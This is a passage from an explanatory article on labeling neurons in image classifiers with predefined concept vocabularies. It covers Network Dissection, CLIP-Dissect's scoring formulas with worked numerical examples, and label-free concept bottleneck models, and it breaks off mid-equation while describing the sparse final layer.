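# Predefined concept vocabularies in CLIP-based interpretation of neural networks

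## What does it mean to read a network with a list of words?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Part of this work is naming the components inside the network. A researcher looks at the inputs that make a component respond and attaches a word to it, such as "dog" or "striped". Networks have too many components for people to do this by hand, so several methods automate it. They take a fixed list of words or phrases, called a vocabulary or concept set, and label each component with the entry that best fits its behavior. Many recent methods measure the fit with CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space.

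The output is easy to read, and a method can produce it for thousands of components in minutes. But someone chose the list before looking inside the network, and the explanation can only use words from that list.

### Neurons, directions and latents

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is a convenient example because researchers have studied much of it neuron by neuron. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. Each image passes through a series of layers that contain about 10,000 neurons in total. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it repeats the same computation at every position in the image. Each neuron (also called a channel) therefore produces a grid of activations,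 and a method that needs one number per image can average the grid.

Some of these neurons are easy to name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own orientation, and a neuron in a later layer that responds to dog heads in any pose. It supports its account of the curve neurons with seven separate arguments, including tests on synthetic images and a hand-written copy of the computation. This is a high standard of evidence, and the researchers spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

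Other neurons can't be fully described with a single word. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues conclude that these share no subtle common feature. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network spreads one feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. In that case, it may be better to name a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons treated as a single feature, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's.

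There are two quite different ways to find one. An analyst can start from a concept. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) takes photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector at right angles to the dividing plane is then the direction for "striped". The alternative is to let a second model find the directions first and to look for names afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes SAEs as models that reconstruct the activations at one place in a network while keeping only a few features active at a time. In the notation of Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, the SAE approximates a layer's activations $x$ as

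$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Each learned feature is called a latent. Gorton's SAEs had two to eight times as many latents as their inputs had neurons, but for any one input most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

Gorton applied the technique to InceptionV1, where it split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The result was mainly one latent for each curve, plus a leftover latent for both, which shrank when Gorton raised the penalty on active features. The SAE also produced latents for curve orientations that no single neuron covers. Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey, but they show that labeling only neurons can miss features that the network has. A unit is the general term for whatever a method sets out to explain, whether a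 neuron, a direction or a latent.

### Network Dissection and its annotated list

Automated labeling against a fixed list began with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which merged five image datasets into one, called Broden. Most images in Broden have pixel-level labels, such as "cat", "leg" or "black". The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a total of 1,197 classes, each corresponding to an English word for an object, part, scene, material, texture or color.

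The method treats every neuron as if its job were to outline one of these concepts. It first finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It then enlarges the neuron's grid to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. Finally it compares the marked region with the annotators' region for each concept, using the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

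$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, provided that the value exceeds 0.04.

A neuron can pass that threshold with very little overlap. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the annotators marked 1,500 as dog, and 100 pixels coincide. The IoU is 100/2,400, or just under 0.042, and the neuron passes as a dog detector. Still, a neuron with low overlap can be a real detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a later version of the method to examine a network that classifies photos by scene. One of its neurons matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, although the training data had no class with that name. They then tested the neuron on ImageNet photos, counting any image with a peak activation above 23.4 as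 an airplane. This rule reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Network Dissection (2017) also gave a reason to study individual neurons. It rotated a layer of 256 neurons, which replaces the neurons with 256 random directions and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts the method could find fell by 80%. Individual neurons are therefore much better places to look for nameable concepts than arbitrary directions, though the SAE results suggest they are not the best places.

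The method's weak point was its list of concepts. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to people. They also tested the labels with human raters. For neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, a gap they attributed to Broden having few low-level colors and textures. Adding a concept meant paying people to outline it in pictures. The 2020 version instead used a segmentation model, a network that marks objects in images, and so reached 1,825 concepts. But that model had also learned from annotated pixels, so the list was still limited to concepts that had been annotated.

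### What CLIP changed

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of fixed length. The measure of agreement between an image embedding $I$ and a text embedding $T$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(I, T) = \frac{I \cdot T}{\lVert I\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

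It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training uses batches of $N$ matching image-caption pairs. The procedure compares every image in the batch with every caption, which gives $N^2$ similarity values. It adjusts both encoders to raise the $N$ values for matching pairs and lower the others. With three pairs, three of the nine values should rise and six should fall. Nobody has to outline anything in the images or choose categories, because the captions already exist.

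The trained text encoder accepts any string. To score the word "whiskers" against a photo, one embeds both and computes their similarity, which requires no labeled photos of whiskers. Repeating this for every image in a collection and every word on a list gives a table of how well each word fits each image, which can replace Broden's annotations. A method then finds the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations.

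The scores in the table apply to whole images, so the method loses information about where in an image a neuron responded. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, call this the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work. They add that it works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and that it might not work for a network that classifies astronomical images. A CLIP-based label thus depends on both CLIP and the network under study, and an error in CLIP can be mistaken for a property of that network.

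CLIP-based methods no longer need images annotated with concepts, but they still choose labels from a predefined list. For example, CLIP-Dissect by default labels each neuron with one of the 20,000 most common English words. These methods take three inputs: the network, a vocabulary, and a probe set, which is the images users show the network while recording its activations. In the original Network Dissection, the probe set and vocabulary both came from one dataset, Broden. With CLIP, users can choose them separately, which is far more flexible but leaves more room for a poor choice. A dog neuron is harder to recognize if the probe set contains no dogs, and it cannot be labeled correctly if the vocabulary lacks "dog".

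### Labeling a unit or training one

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts with the words and trains a network to match them, whereas the methods so far start with a unit and then find a word for it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the designer fixes a list of concepts and trains a network to score each of them. A second stage then predicts the class from those scores alone. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a class. For bird photos, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and the classes were 200 species. For knee x-rays, there were ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and the output was a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that score and see whether the grade changes.

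Koh and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from the neurons of an ordinary bird classifier. The error was about 9%, compared with about 3% in the bottleneck models. Labeling methods may therefore be applied to a network that never learned the concepts on the list, or at least not in a form that is easy to read off. The bottleneck models were less accurate at classifying the birds, however, with the best version misclassifying 20% compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

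Concept bottleneck models originally needed concept annotations for training, a requirement that had also limited Network Dissection. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) that CLIP scores can replace these annotations. A label on a neuron in an existing network is a claim about a model trained for another purpose, and it may be false. A bottleneck instead uses the words to describe the units of a new classifier, and it remains an open question whether each trained unit tracks its word.

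### Wrong word, absent word, no word

A method can choose a spurious label, a word for something the unit does not represent, even when its vocabulary contains the right word. The final layer of a classifier is a good place to test for this, because each neuron there stands for one class and the correct label is the name of that class. Oikarinen and Weng tested Network Dissection on the final layer of a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Broden contained the exact name for 267 of these neurons, and Network Dissection chose it for 44% of those 267. The test counts near-synonyms as errors, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat higher. When the right word is in the vocabulary, better scoring could in principle correct a spurious label.

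If the vocabulary has no entry for what a unit represents, the concept is missing and the list needs to be longer or better chosen. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names of ImageNet's classes, then uses a language model to propose more words and tests each on generated images. One neuron was first labelled "pool table" but responded more strongly to "weightlifting". A neuron in InceptionV1 is a milder case. Network Dissection matched it best with "cat", which is related to what the neuron seems to detect, whiskers that point left. The exact concept could not be on the list because Broden, the dataset that supplied the labels, had merged labels that differed only in details such as "left" or "top".

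Sometimes a concept can't be added to the list because no word for it exists. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that machines form concepts that people lack. Its example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern that nobody has yet identified. The paper also cites work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts and taught them to four grandmasters. People may therefore be able to understand a concept even when they have no established word for it.

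The border between a concept missing from the list and a novel concept is not sharp. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help detect the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such a feature and named it a "high-low frequency detector". A list of common single words would not contain that phrase, even though it is only three words long. Hewitt and colleagues grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but they argue that a long description is too clumsy to combine with others and reason with.

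A reader may not be able to tell from a label such as "pool table" whether it is correct, a scoring error, or only the closest entry in the list. Network Dissection at least leaves a neuron unlabeled when no concept passes the threshold, but a method that always returns the best-scoring entry gives every unit a label.

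## How does CLIP-Dissect choose a word for a neuron?

CLIP-Dissect scores every vocabulary entry against a neuron and keeps the one with the highest score. Oikarinen and Weng tested four scoring formulas on neurons with a known correct label. The share of neurons given the right word ranged from 15.9% to 95.0%, depending on the formula.

### The three steps

The method starts with a probe set of $N$ images and a vocabulary of $M$ words, and its first step doesn't involve the network under study at all. CLIP embeds each image $x_i$ as $I_i$ and each word $t_j$ as $T_j$, and the inner product of the two fills one cell of a matrix $P$:

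$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

Each row of $P$ belongs to an image and each column to a word. If the embeddings have length 1, the inner product equals their cosine similarity. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and a list of 20,000 words, $P$ has a billion entries.

In the second step, CLIP-Dissect runs the same images through the network under study. It averages each neuron's grid of activations into one number per image. The $N$ averages for neuron $k$ form the activation vector $q_k$.

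The third step compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$. The label is the word $t_l$ with the most similar column:

$$l = \arg\max_m \; \mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P)$$

If a neuron detects zebras, its activations should be high on the same images where the "zebra" column has high CLIP scores. The images don't have to contain zebras, as long as the activations and scores rise and fall together. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 22 of 59 bird-species neurons using a probe set that contained no birds.

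What remains is to define "most similar", and the four formulas are four answers to that.

### Cosine similarity and rank reorder

The obvious choice is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and the word's column, written $P_{:,m}$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = \frac{P_{:,m}^{\top}\, q_k}{\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert\, \lVert q_k\rVert}$$

Oikarinen and Weng suspect that this formula, which got 15.9%, gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. As an invented example, suppose a neuron responds equally to 50 zebra photos out of 50,000 images and not at all to the rest. CLIP scores "zebra" at 0.30 on the zebra photos and 0.20 on everything else, and "savanna" at 0.24 and 0.15 respectively. "Zebra" scores higher on the zebra photos, but the norm $\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert$ in the denominator comes almost entirely from the other 49,950 images, where "savanna" has lower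 scores. The cosine is 0.047 for "zebra" and 0.051 for "savanna", so the formula wrongly picks "savanna".

Rank reorder avoids this problem by using only the order of the CLIP scores. It takes the neuron's activations and reassigns them, giving the largest activation to the image with the highest CLIP score for the word, the second largest to the next image, and so on. The result is a new vector $q'_k$, and the similarity is the negative distance between the two:

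$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = -\lVert q'_k - q_k \rVert_p$$

Suppose the activations on three images are 9, 5 and 1. A word whose CLIP scores put the images in the same order leaves the vector unchanged, and the similarity is 0, the maximum. A word whose scores reverse the order changes the vector to 1, 5 and 9. Oikarinen and Weng used $p = 3$, which makes the distance $(8^3 + 0^3 + 8^3)^{1/3}$ and the similarity about −10.1. They applied the formula only to the 5% of images that activate the neuron most.

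### WPMI

The other two formulas come from information theory. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) works with $B_k$, the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most strongly. It rewards a word for being probable given those images and penalizes it for being probable in general:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \log p(t_m \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Neither probability is available directly, so Oikarinen and Weng build both from the matrix $P$.

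They begin with a single image. A softmax over the vocabulary turns the image's row of CLIP scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{aP_{i,j}}}$$

This is the probability CLIP would assign to the word if it classified the image using the vocabulary as its classes. A larger value of the constant $a$, which the paper calls a temperature, concentrates more of the probability on the words with the highest CLIP scores.

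For the whole set $B_k$, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual images, which gives the probability that every image in the set has the concept:

$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in B_k} p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

The remaining term, $p(t_m)$, is the probability that the word describes a random set of images. Nobody knows the true distribution of such sets, so the method uses the other neurons as a sample. If $C$ is the set of neurons in the layer, then

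$$p(t_m) \approx \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \; \prod_{x_i \in B_j} p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

A word that fits the top images of many neurons gets a high average and therefore a large penalty. The paper's settings for WPMI are 28 top images, $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$.

Without the penalty, WPMI would choose the word with the highest average CLIP score on the neuron's top images. When two words are compared for the same neuron, the softmax denominators are the same for both and cancel out, so their values of $\log p(t_m \mid B_k)$ differ by $a$ times the difference between their summed CLIP scores.

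### Zebra or horse?

In this example with invented numbers, the penalty changes a neuron's label. The neuron has two top images, the vocabulary contains only "zebra" and "horse", and $a = 10$.

| | "zebra" | "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, first image | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CLIP score, second image | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Probability, first image | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Probability, second image | 0.550 | 0.450 |
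| Product of the probabilities | 0.342 | 0.170 |
| Average product over the layer | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Product divided by layer average | 1.14 | 1.70 |

"Zebra" has the higher CLIP score on both images, and its product is about twice as large. But it also scores well for the layer's other neurons, with an average of 0.30, whereas "horse" averages only 0.10. With $\lambda = 1$, taking the logarithm of the last row gives a WPMI of 0.13 for "zebra" and 0.53 for "horse", so CLIP-Dissect labels the neuron "horse".

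The chosen word depends on $\lambda$. At the paper's WPMI setting of 0.6, "zebra" scores −0.35 and "horse" scores −0.39, so CLIP-Dissect chooses "zebra". The two words tie at a $\lambda$ of about 0.64.

"Horse" is the better label if CLIP tends to score "zebra" highly for any photo of a hoofed animal, because the penalty then corrects a bias in CLIP. But if the layer has many neurons that detect zebras, the penalty removes the correct label from one of them. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, because both raise the layer average in the same way. The penalty also makes a neuron's label depend partly on the other neurons in its layer, so the same activations on the same images could get a different word in a different layer.

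### SoftWPMI

WPMI counts the top 28 images equally and ignores the rest. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the right number of images is unclear and could vary from neuron to neuron. Their formula, SoftWPMI, replaces the cutoff with a probability that each image belongs in the set.

The derivation assumes that each neuron has a true set $B_k$, consisting of the images that show its concept. Let $X_i$ be 1 if image $x_i$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The product from WPMI can then run over the whole probe set:

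$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i} p(t_m \mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

An image outside the set contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. Now suppose that $X_i$ is uncertain, and write $\pi_i$ for the probability that the image is in the set. The expected value of its factor is

$$\pi_i \, p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - \pi_i) = 1 + \pi_i \,\bigl(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\bigr)$$

If the $X_i$ are independent of each other, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Taking the logarithm gives a sum, which replaces the first term of WPMI:

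$$\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(t_m \mid B_k)\bigr] = \sum_{x_i} \log\Bigl(1 + \pi_i \bigl(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\bigr)\Bigr)$$

In the penalty, the soft product likewise replaces the original product in the average over the layer. When every $\pi_i$ is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary WPMI.

Oikarinen and Weng based $\pi_i$ on the images' activation ranks, which gave better results than using the activations themselves. They set $\pi_i$ to 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, decreased it linearly to 0.97 for the 100th, and set it to 0 for all others. They used $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$.

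The drop from 0.998 to 0.97 has little effect in the zebra example. Using those two values for the two images changes the products only from 0.342 and 0.170 to 0.351 and 0.177. With a realistic vocabulary the effect is large. If CLIP scored 20,000 words equally, each would have a probability of 0.00005 on any given image. A word that scores 0.1 higher than the others has about 2.7 times that probability, which is still tiny. On the top image, where $1 - \pi_i$ is 0.002, the higher-scoring word's factor is about 4% larger than an ordinary word's. The advantage is just under 2% on the 10th image and 0.3% on the 100th. The first image therefore counts about 15 times as much as the last of the 100 images SoftWPMI uses, and the top few have most of the influence on the label.

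### The four formulas compared

Oikarinen and Weng presented their results in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The main test uses the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the correct label for each neuron is its class name. In one version of the test, the vocabulary consists of the 1,000 class names, and a label counts only if it is exactly right. In the other, the vocabulary is the list of 20,000 common English words, which often lacks the exact name. The score is then the similarity in meaning between the chosen word and the class name, as measured by a language model called mpnet. These are the results with ImageNet validation images as the probe set:

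| Similarity function | Exact class name (1,000 choices) | Similarity to class name (20,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 0.282 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 0.490 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 0.530 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 0.526 |

Random guessing would get 0.1% of the class names right, so even the cosine formula does better than chance. SoftWPMI clearly leads on exact names but does about as well as WPMI on the longer list. It has the best average on both measures across four probe sets, and Oikarinen and Weng made it the default.

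The 95% figure comes from favorable conditions. The correct name was always on the list, the probe set contained 50 photos of every class, and each of these neurons had been trained to respond to exactly one class. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the WPMI settings that worked best on the final layer of ResNet-50, the same layer they used for the comparison. This probably raised WPMI's score a little, which makes SoftWPMI's lead on exact names more convincing. CLIP-Dissect did less well on the scene classifier, where it named 58% of the neurons correctly using the Broden vocabulary. Network Dissection had named 44% with the same vocabulary.

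CLIP-Dissect is mostly used on hidden layers, where there are no correct labels to check against. Two of the paper's experiments give indirect evidence about the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. One uses labels alone to guess the network's prediction. For each image, it finds the hidden neuron that contributes most to the predicted class, then picks the class name closest in meaning to that neuron's label. For the same neurons, the guess was correct for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect labels, compared with 3.4% for Network Dissection and 2.3% for MILAN, a method that writes descriptions with a captioning model. Low accuracy is expected, since the neuron that contributes most to "zebra" may well detect grass or legs.

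The second experiment uses the roughly two million weights that connect this layer to the final one. A hidden neuron with a large positive weight to a class should tend to have a label similar to that class's name. The correlation between weight and similarity was 0.12 over all the weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest. Both are weak, but random labels would have produced no correlation.

Cosine similarity later did much better in a different setting. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared formulas by how well they separate correct from incorrect labels, again on neurons with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine 0.87 and WPMI 0.80. The numbers for each concept came from human labels or a model's estimate of them, instead of raw CLIP products. True labels are 0 on every image without the concept, so those images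 add nothing to the norm. This fits the savanna example and suggests that cosine did poorly in 2023 because it was combined with raw CLIP scores.

The same study found a weakness in WPMI. A good formula should give a lower score when a concept becomes too broad, such as when "animal" replaces "dog" for a neuron that detects only dogs. The test simulated this by randomly marking extra images as showing the concept until the number of marked images had doubled. WPMI's score fell noticeably for only 59% of neurons, whereas correlation's fell for more than 99%. The outcome for WPMI depended on its settings, and Oikarinen and colleagues call it a borderline case. The weakness arises because the formula uses only the images that activate the neuron most. A cat photo that doesn't activate the neuron is evidence against "animal", but it is left out of the calculation. Only the penalty for common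 words counteracts labels that are too broad.

### Running time

CLIP-Dissect labeled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. Compositional Explanations, which searches for logical combinations of Broden concepts, took well over 14 hours.

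CLIP-Dissect is fast because CLIP and the network each process every probe image only once, and everything after that is arithmetic on stored numbers. Each pass through the network records the activations of all its neurons. The matrix $P$ doesn't depend on the network, so it can be reused for a second network. The method also requires no training, and SoftWPMI needs only 100 images per neuron.

### Limits and later methods

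CLIP-Dissect's main limitation is that it loses spatial information, partly because CLIP scores whole images and partly because the second step averages activations. If one cell in a 7-by-7 grid has an activation of 10 and the other 48 have 0, the average is about 0.2. An activation of 0.5 in every cell gives a higher average, although the first image is probably better evidence of what the neuron detects. The problem is worst in early layers, where neurons respond to simple local patterns and CLIP-Dissect can label them with objects that have those patterns. For example, it labeled one such neuron "zebra" when the neuron was probably detecting stripes.

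One remedy is to crop each top image to the region where the neuron is most active. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, then group the crops by appearance and use CLIP to find words for each group. They then generate images from each word and check whether the neuron responds. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, images generated from the new method's labels activated the neuron 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. This overstates the advantage somewhat, because the new method uses the same kind of check to reject labels. On final-layer neurons, the two methods performed almost equally. The new method's labels were slightly closer to the class names when the vocabulary was 3,000 common words (0.455 against 0.446), but CLIP-Dissect's labels were slightly closer when it was Broden's concepts.

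Oikarinen and Weng argue that the second limitation, the reliance on CLIP, will ease with time because a better model can replace CLIP without changing the algorithm. The new model would only supply a new matrix $P$. A specialized field such as astronomy would still need a CLIP-like model trained on its own images and text.

The third limitation is that each neuron gets one simple term, which cannot fully describe a polysemantic neuron or one that responds to different things at different levels of activation. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels usually fit the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most. Many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label, although color labels fit better. SoftWPMI wouldn't detect this because it uses only 100 images, or 0.2% of the ImageNet validation set. Oikarinen and Weng also tried two-word labels, made by pairing words from each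 neuron's 100 best single-word labels. The first results were promising, but the search was slow and the labels varied in quality.

Later methods go further in assigning multiple words to a neuron. *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) averages each word's CLIP score over the neuron's top images and subtracts the average score of a bare template such as "a photo of". It keeps every word whose result is close to the highest. The subtraction is the same for every word, so it affects how many words are kept but not which one ranks first. The top word is the one with the highest average CLIP score, so the method is close to WPMI without the penalty.

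That makes it a rough test of whether the penalty helps, and the results are mixed. On the final layer of ResNet-50, with class names as the vocabulary, Ahn and colleagues' method found the exact name for 95.5% of neurons, compared with 93.3% in their own run of CLIP-Dissect. With about 80,000 nouns from the dictionary database WordNet, the gap was wider, at 64.5% to 45.6%. On a network that classifies scenes, again with class names as the vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect did better, at 72.3% to 66.0%. The comparison favors Ahn and colleagues' method because it can return several words, which gives it more chances to include the right one.

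*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. It tests an explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations and correlating the predictions with the real values. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single words. LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues that tests words on generated images, also scores higher than CLIP-Dissect for ResNet-50 on the CoSy benchmark, with 0.97 against 0.87. LINE used words that a language model proposed along the way, so part of the gain may come from not being limited to the original list.

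## How does a label-free concept bottleneck model build a classifier from a word list?

A label-free concept bottleneck model trains one new neuron for each word on its list, with CLIP's scores for that word as the target. "Label-free" means nobody has to mark which images show which concept. The method still needs the class of every training image, because its last step trains an ordinary classifier.

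Oikarinen and colleagues build the model on top of an existing trained network, called the backbone, which they leave unchanged. They add two linear layers. One converts the backbone's features into a score for each concept, and the other converts those scores into a class. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes the vocabulary, and a series of filters prunes it.
2. CLIP and the backbone each process all the training images.
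3. The concept layer learns to match CLIP's scores.
4. The final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

### A language model writes the list

In the original concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, people specified the concepts. The label-free version prompts GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to list the most important features for recognizing each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each prompt contains two sample answers, which are the same for every dataset, and runs twice. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed flippers, a wet suit and a diving tank.

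GPT-3 receives only the class names, not the images, so its word list for a class such as "scuba diver" reflects general knowledge that may not match the photos in a particular dataset.

The number of concepts grows with the number of classes. After filtering, the main models had 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes), 824 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 2,202 for the scene dataset Places365, and 4,505 for ImageNet. For the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about important features and got 211 concepts.

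### Five filters

Oikarinen and colleagues show the filters at work on a fresh CIFAR-10 list of 177 concepts:

| What the filter removes | Examples | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Concepts with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "a cat", "cars", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Concepts with a similarity above 0.9 to another concept | "4 wheels" (like "four wheels"), "the ocean" (like "the sea") | 154 |
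| Concepts whose five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
| Concepts whose trained neuron has a similarity below 0.45 to CLIP's scores | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The filter for class names prevents circular explanations. In a model trained without filters, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters, the largest belonged to four wheels and a steering wheel. This filter and the one for duplicates compare texts using CLIP's text encoder and the language model mpnet. They can also remove informative concepts, such as "animal", which was too close to "dog" but would help to separate a dog from a truck.

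The last two filters depend on what CLIP and the backbone can detect. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the CLIP filter as removing concepts that aren't present in the training data, but it only tests whether CLIP gives any images a high score. CIFAR-10 contains cats, dogs, deer and horses, so its photos show legs. It also contains cars and trucks, yet "a wheel" failed the final test. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and CLIP tends to give low scores to images at such low resolution. The finished list doesn't show whether a concept is absent because it was irrelevant or because CLIP failed to recognize it.

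Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cutoffs mainly by trial and error, looking for values that produced the most useful and explainable models. They picked 0.45 by hand as the cutoff for counting a neuron as interpretable. Four of the five cutoffs are the same for every dataset. The fifth, the CLIP cutoff, is 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet, partly because the top five scores tend to be higher in larger image collections.

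On ImageNet, the filters cut a list of 9,087 concepts to 4,380. The duplicate filter has the largest effect there, and without it 6,515 concepts would remain. The filters hardly affect accuracy. They are meant to make the explanations readable and the model smaller.

### Training neurons to follow CLIP

In the second step, CLIP scores every training image against every concept, producing the same kind of matrix $P$ that CLIP-Dissect uses, and the backbone converts each image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$. This step takes most of the computing time, but the results can be reused for another model on the same dataset.

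In the third step, a matrix $W_c$ with one row per concept turns the features into concept scores:

$$f_c(x) = W_c f(x)$$

Each row is a direction in the backbone's feature space, and the method treats its output as a new neuron. The activations of neuron $i$ on all the training images form a vector $q_i$. Training should make $q_i$ resemble $P_{:,i}$, the column of CLIP scores for concept $i$.

CLIP-Dissect's best formula, SoftWPMI, can't guide this training. It depends on the ranking of the images, and a small change to an activation usually leaves the ranking as it was, so there is no slope for the training to follow. Plain cosine similarity does have a slope, but it was by far the least accurate of the four formulas. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore designed a variant called "cos cubed". It shifts and rescales each vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (marked with a bar), raises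 every entry to the third power, and then takes the cosine. Training minimizes the negative sum over all $M$ concepts:

$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\bar q_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_{:,i}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_i^{\,3}\rVert_2 \, \lVert \bar P_{:,i}^{\,3}\rVert_2}$$

In the earlier "savanna" example, cosine similarity chose the wrong word because that word had lower scores on irrelevant images. Rescaling each column to have an average of 0 removes this advantage, so the two words tie.

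Cubing makes the images with the strongest responses count for more. Suppose the neuron and the CLIP score are both three standard deviations above average on one image, and both one standard deviation above average on another. These images would add 9 and 1 to the dot product without cubing, but they add 27 × 27 = 729 and 1 with it. The similarity therefore depends mostly on whether the neuron matches CLIP on the images that fit the concept best, and much less on how the neuron orders the thousands of images that have little to do with it. Cubing also preserves the sign, whereas squaring would make a score far below average look like one far above it.

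Cos cubed can be used for training, but it is less accurate than SoftWPMI for naming neurons. CLIP-Dissect named 87.4% of ResNet-50's final-layer neurons correctly with cos cubed and 95.0% with SoftWPMI. Across four probe sets, the averages were 63.3% and 76.8%.

Training stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall, and the fifth filter then removes neurons with a similarity below 0.45. Each neuron is trained to match CLIP's scores for its word, so if CLIP gives kitchen strainers high scores for "a hat", the neuron learns to do the same.

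### A sparse final layer

The fourth step trains the weights $W_F$ that lead from concepts to classes. With thousands of concepts, a class could draw a little on each of them, and nobody could follow the result. The training objective therefore adds a penalty on the weights, called an elastic net, to the usual classification loss $L_{ce}$:

$$\min_{W_F,\, b_F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ce}\bigl(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F,\; y_i\bigr) + \lambda R_\alpha(W_F)$$

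$$R_\alpha(W_F) = (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert W_F\rVert_{1,1}$$

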